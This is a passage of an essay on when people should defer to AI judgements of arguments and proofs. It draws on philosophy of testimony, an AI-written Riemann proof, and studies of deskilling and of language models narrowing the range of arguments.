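Suppose the residents are happy for the council to delegate, and the evaluator has a long record of correct verdicts that anyone can inspect. The councillors could then adopt its verdict on every letter without weighing the reasons. A councillor already takes a tablet for her blood pressure without reading the drug trials, and uses a calculator without redoing its long division. If she checked everything she relied on, she would have time for nothing else. By accepting the evaluator's verdict on the car-park reply, she can spend the afternoon she saves talking to the people who use the pharmacy.

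Deference is therefore normal and often wise. Anyone who wants people to keep judging arguments for themselves, even when a machine judges them better, has to say what people would lose by stopping.

### Knowing that and understanding why

If the evaluator rules that the car-park reply fails, a councillor who trusts it knows that the reply fails. But if someone then suggests a different car park, 40 metres from the pharmacy, she can't tell whether this changes anything, because she never learned what was wrong with the first one. A colleague who understands that 400 metres is too far for people with bad hips can see that 40 metres probably isn't.

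Philosophers have discussed this gap mostly in connection with morality. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks why trusting someone's word on a moral question can seem odd or even wrong, when we learn so much else that way. One explanation she considers is that people should try to gain and use moral understanding instead. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Hills takes moral understanding to mean being able to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions.

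A verdict alone can't give the councillor these abilities, but an explanation might. The evaluator could add that the people in question can't walk 400 metres, and once she understands that point, she can deal with the new offer herself. But to understand it, she has to judge that the distance is relevant to whether the reply works, so she can't gain this understanding simply by trusting the evaluator.

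Some philosophers disagree, because they think understanding is just having enough knowledge, which testimony can pass on. But even if she had the evaluator's verdict for every distance from 40 metres to 400, she still would not know how to judge a proposal to put a bench halfway.

*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, grants that testimony provides knowledge at best. It argues that this makes relying on testimony less than ideal, but doesn't show that people would do better to ignore reliable testimony. That seems right. If a councillor set aside a correct verdict to work the matter out for herself, and got it wrong, her attempt to understand would harm the people who need their medicine. She can also adopt the verdict now and work out the reasons later.

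*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it leaves out first-hand experience. A councillor who once spent a winter on crutches knows something about walking 400 metres that she might never have learned from an explanation. If she delegated her judgement, she would keep that knowledge but have fewer chances to use it.

### An unreadable proof

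The gap between knowing and understanding is easier to see in mathematics, where people can be sure of a result that nobody understands. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede start from the observation that, for most of history, someone had to grasp the ideas that make a new theorem true in order to prove it. They could then share those ideas with other mathematicians, who built on them. Readers could also believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they could check the whole proof themselves.

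Proofs written by people are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, yet surprisingly they still settle questions. The standard explanation is that someone could, in principle, convert them into formal proofs. This suggests that readable proofs are only rough versions of an ideal formal proof. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-written formal proofs might lead mathematicians to rethink that ideal. They propose that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. They think Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet this standard.

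Other writers support parts of this argument. Avigad (2026) holds in *Mathematical Understanding* that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding as well as true statements. Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable for knowledge. For example, a proof with a gap might still introduce a method that mathematicians use for decades.

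De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing, but "empty" is too strong. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a proof of the hypothesis would remove that assumption. Duede himself argues, with Davey in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, that the opacity of language models is an obstacle to gaining mathematical knowledge from them, but that a proof checker which automates human reasoning can overcome it. So the dispute is less about whether mathematicians would know that the hypothesis is true than about how much that knowledge would be worth without the ideas behind it.

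The proof is also unreadable partly because Alpöge made the code long on purpose, thinking he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke, and Landymore gives the real figure as about 60,000. Anthropic's much shorter version appeared within days, so it is too early to conclude that nobody will ever learn anything from the proof.

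There is still reason to expect more proofs like it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) points out that training rewards these models mainly for producing proofs that pass the proof checker, legible or not. Developers could reward clarity too, but then somebody or something would have to judge what is clear.

### Who judges the machine's explanations?

An AGI that met the demanding standard would explain things as well as the best human teachers. It could turn the Riemann proof into a readable book and tell the councillor exactly why the car-park reply fails. Unreadable results might then be a temporary problem.

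Another machine could check whether such an explanation is correct, but its success also depends on the person who hears it, because even an accurate explanation fails if she learns nothing from it. She can also misjudge how much she has learned. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews evidence on reliance on AI, including controlled experiments in which people using ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning but overestimated how well they had done. A fluent explanation could easily leave a councillor thinking she understands more than she does.

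A better test is to ask her about a new case, such as the car park 40 metres away. A machine could set and mark this test, but it couldn't take it for her, because part of understanding why a reply fails is being able to judge similar replies. So even if an AGI took over all the grading of explanations, anyone who wanted to understand one would still have to use their own judgement.

People who want to understand a subject have a reason to judge arguments about it for themselves, but nobody wants to understand everything. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2025) argues that a group needs both reflective understanding of why things are true and reliable transmission of truths to be rational. But not every member needs to understand every subject. A town can manage if only a few people understand its drains, though its council needs somebody who understands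 why it dismissed an objection, because the person who raised it may ask.

### Should a verdict replace your own reasons?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that when you recognise someone as an authority on a subject, their verdict should replace your own reasons, not merely add to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces this "pre-emption" view to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers how it would apply to machines. The main argument for the view is that if an evaluator is reliably better than you, mixing your opinion with its verdicts will make you less accurate than simply accepting them.

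Suppose the evaluator is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a councillor on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23% of the questions, made up of 19% where only she is wrong and 4% where only the evaluator is. If she always adopts its verdict, she will be right 95% of the time. If she keeps her own view in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy will fall to 87.5%.

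On the rival view, which Lange prefers, the verdict is one piece of evidence to weigh along with the rest. In this example both views lead her to the same answers, but with different confidence. When she and the evaluator agree, the odds that they are right are 76 to 1 (0.76 to 0.01). When they disagree, the odds favour the evaluator by less than 5 to 1 (0.19 to 0.04). If she ignores her own opinion, she will be 95% sure in both cases. So her judgement is useful even if she never acts on it against the evaluator, because she can use it to find the questions that deserve a second look. This benefit disappears if the evaluator has already allowed for everything she knows. Lange worries that people will assume it has because its record is so good.

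Lange recommends deferring by default to an AI that has proved itself, but holding back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field where the AI has proved itself
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- you have reasons of your own that it plausibly didn't consider

For example, a councillor who heard this morning that the minibus company has gone bankrupt shouldn't defer to the evaluator's verdict from last week. To apply the rule, she has to decide whether her news is relevant and whether the evaluator already had it. That is much easier than judging the whole case. She can also give the evaluator the news and ask again.

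Lange also argues that this approach stops experts from losing their skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. This seems optimistic. If exceptions come up once in a hundred cases, experts who defer in the other 99 will get little practice.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine can be an authority. Rico Hauswald has taken the idea seriously, and *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* counts him among those who revise older concepts to suit AI. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. The council doesn't have to settle this, because it is sensible to believe a thermometer that has always been right, even though nobody holds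 it accountable or calls it an expert. Accountability matters more after a mistake, when residents will want someone to answer for it.

### What happens to people's own skills?

A councillor who defers to an AI evaluator for years might lose the ability to judge arguments without it. That would be a problem even if the evaluator were reliable, because people would have to check it again whenever its developer changed it, and some of those checks depend on human judgement.

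*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments. Some participants had an AI assistant that could provide correct answers on request, while the others worked without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI |
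|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a better design | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to six points. In the first and third experiments, people who had used AI also skipped significantly more problems.

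In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards. Pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so some people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing their assistant. The people without AI had also just practised on their own, so those with AI may have missed some practice rather than lost a skill they already had.

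Some evidence suggests that experts can lose skill after working with AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. After months of working with AI, they found fewer growths without it than they had before. The study was observational, so something else that changed over those months might explain the drop.

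Other research found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and their unaided essays were clearer and more relevant to the question. The essays improved more among students who had used AI to explain concepts. Students who had used it to draft their text wrote slightly better essays at the time, but that advantage had disappeared a week later.

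The two sets of results are compatible. Liu's participants were practising a procedure, and most had the assistant carry it out. Contractor and Reyes's students were learning new facts and ideas, and more of them asked for explanations than for drafts. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Training in reasoning still seems useful when people have AI. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,000 students in which access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning improved their work in different ways. OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, collaborated on that study.

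Earlier tools also give some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. It also cites evidence that people who use technology have a lower risk of cognitive impairment, but that may be because people whose memory is failing give up their devices. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, though. A council that reads only the evaluator's verdicts has handed over that kind of decision too, which makes it more like the people who asked for answers.

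People can avoid some of the harm without giving up AI. Maier and colleagues had people practise fractions with an assistant that gave full solutions only on request. Some regularly saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer, and raised the odds of success on a later unaided test by about half. Offering ten points for a correct answer reached without much help, and one for a copied answer, made no detectable difference. The council could similarly have each councillor judge a few letters before seeing the evaluator's verdicts. None of these experiments tested whether people can tell if a reply answers an objection, so nobody knows how quickly that skill fades or how much practice would preserve it.

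### Fewer arguments to judge

Even a perfect judge of arguments can judge only the ones that someone has thought of. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's essays with those of five leading language models on 195 questions from a *New York Times* debate series. Of the people's main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. For longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the shares were 78.6% and 18.4%.

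Since some debates had more writers than others, the researchers calculated how often an argument would be unique in a sample of fixed size. If an argument matches d of the others in a group of n, the chance that a sample of m arguments including it contains no match is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, nine people wrote about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Two of them argued for keeping basic hygiene but dropping the neurotic pursuit of sterility. In a sample of five, each of those arguments has no match C(7, 4)/C(8, 4) = 35/70 of the time, so it counts as half unique. All five models made that argument, so none of theirs was unique.

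A language model decided which arguments matched. It agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of a sample of pairs, which is good evidence that AI can judge whether one argument repeats another. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and models, because newspaper editors tend to invite writers who will disagree with each other. The researchers also reduced each model's essays on a question to one representative argument, which hid any variety among them.

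Models did better when the researchers asked for a varied set of essays. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. No human writer had made many of the new arguments, and a council could find those useful. Each model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, the five models found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

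Using AI doesn't always make people's work more alike. Contractor and Reyes found that essays students wrote with AI were no more similar to each other than essays written without it. But in mathematics, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared proofs by the earlier results they cite, and found that AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs.

An evaluator could make the narrowing worse. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges designed to reflect human preferences favoured common arguments, as well as essays written by language models. Residents who noticed such a preference would have a reason to let a chatbot write their letters. An evaluator with that bias wouldn't be fully reliable, but testing its verdicts might not reveal how many arguments people had stopped sending.

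The models' supporting points also tended to be general and hedged, while people's were more often concrete and specific to the topic. An AGI's answer would very likely cover people who can't walk far, because access is a common concern in town planning. It is much less likely to include the fact that the handrail outside the pharmacy came loose last week, unless a resident who still thinks about such things reports it.
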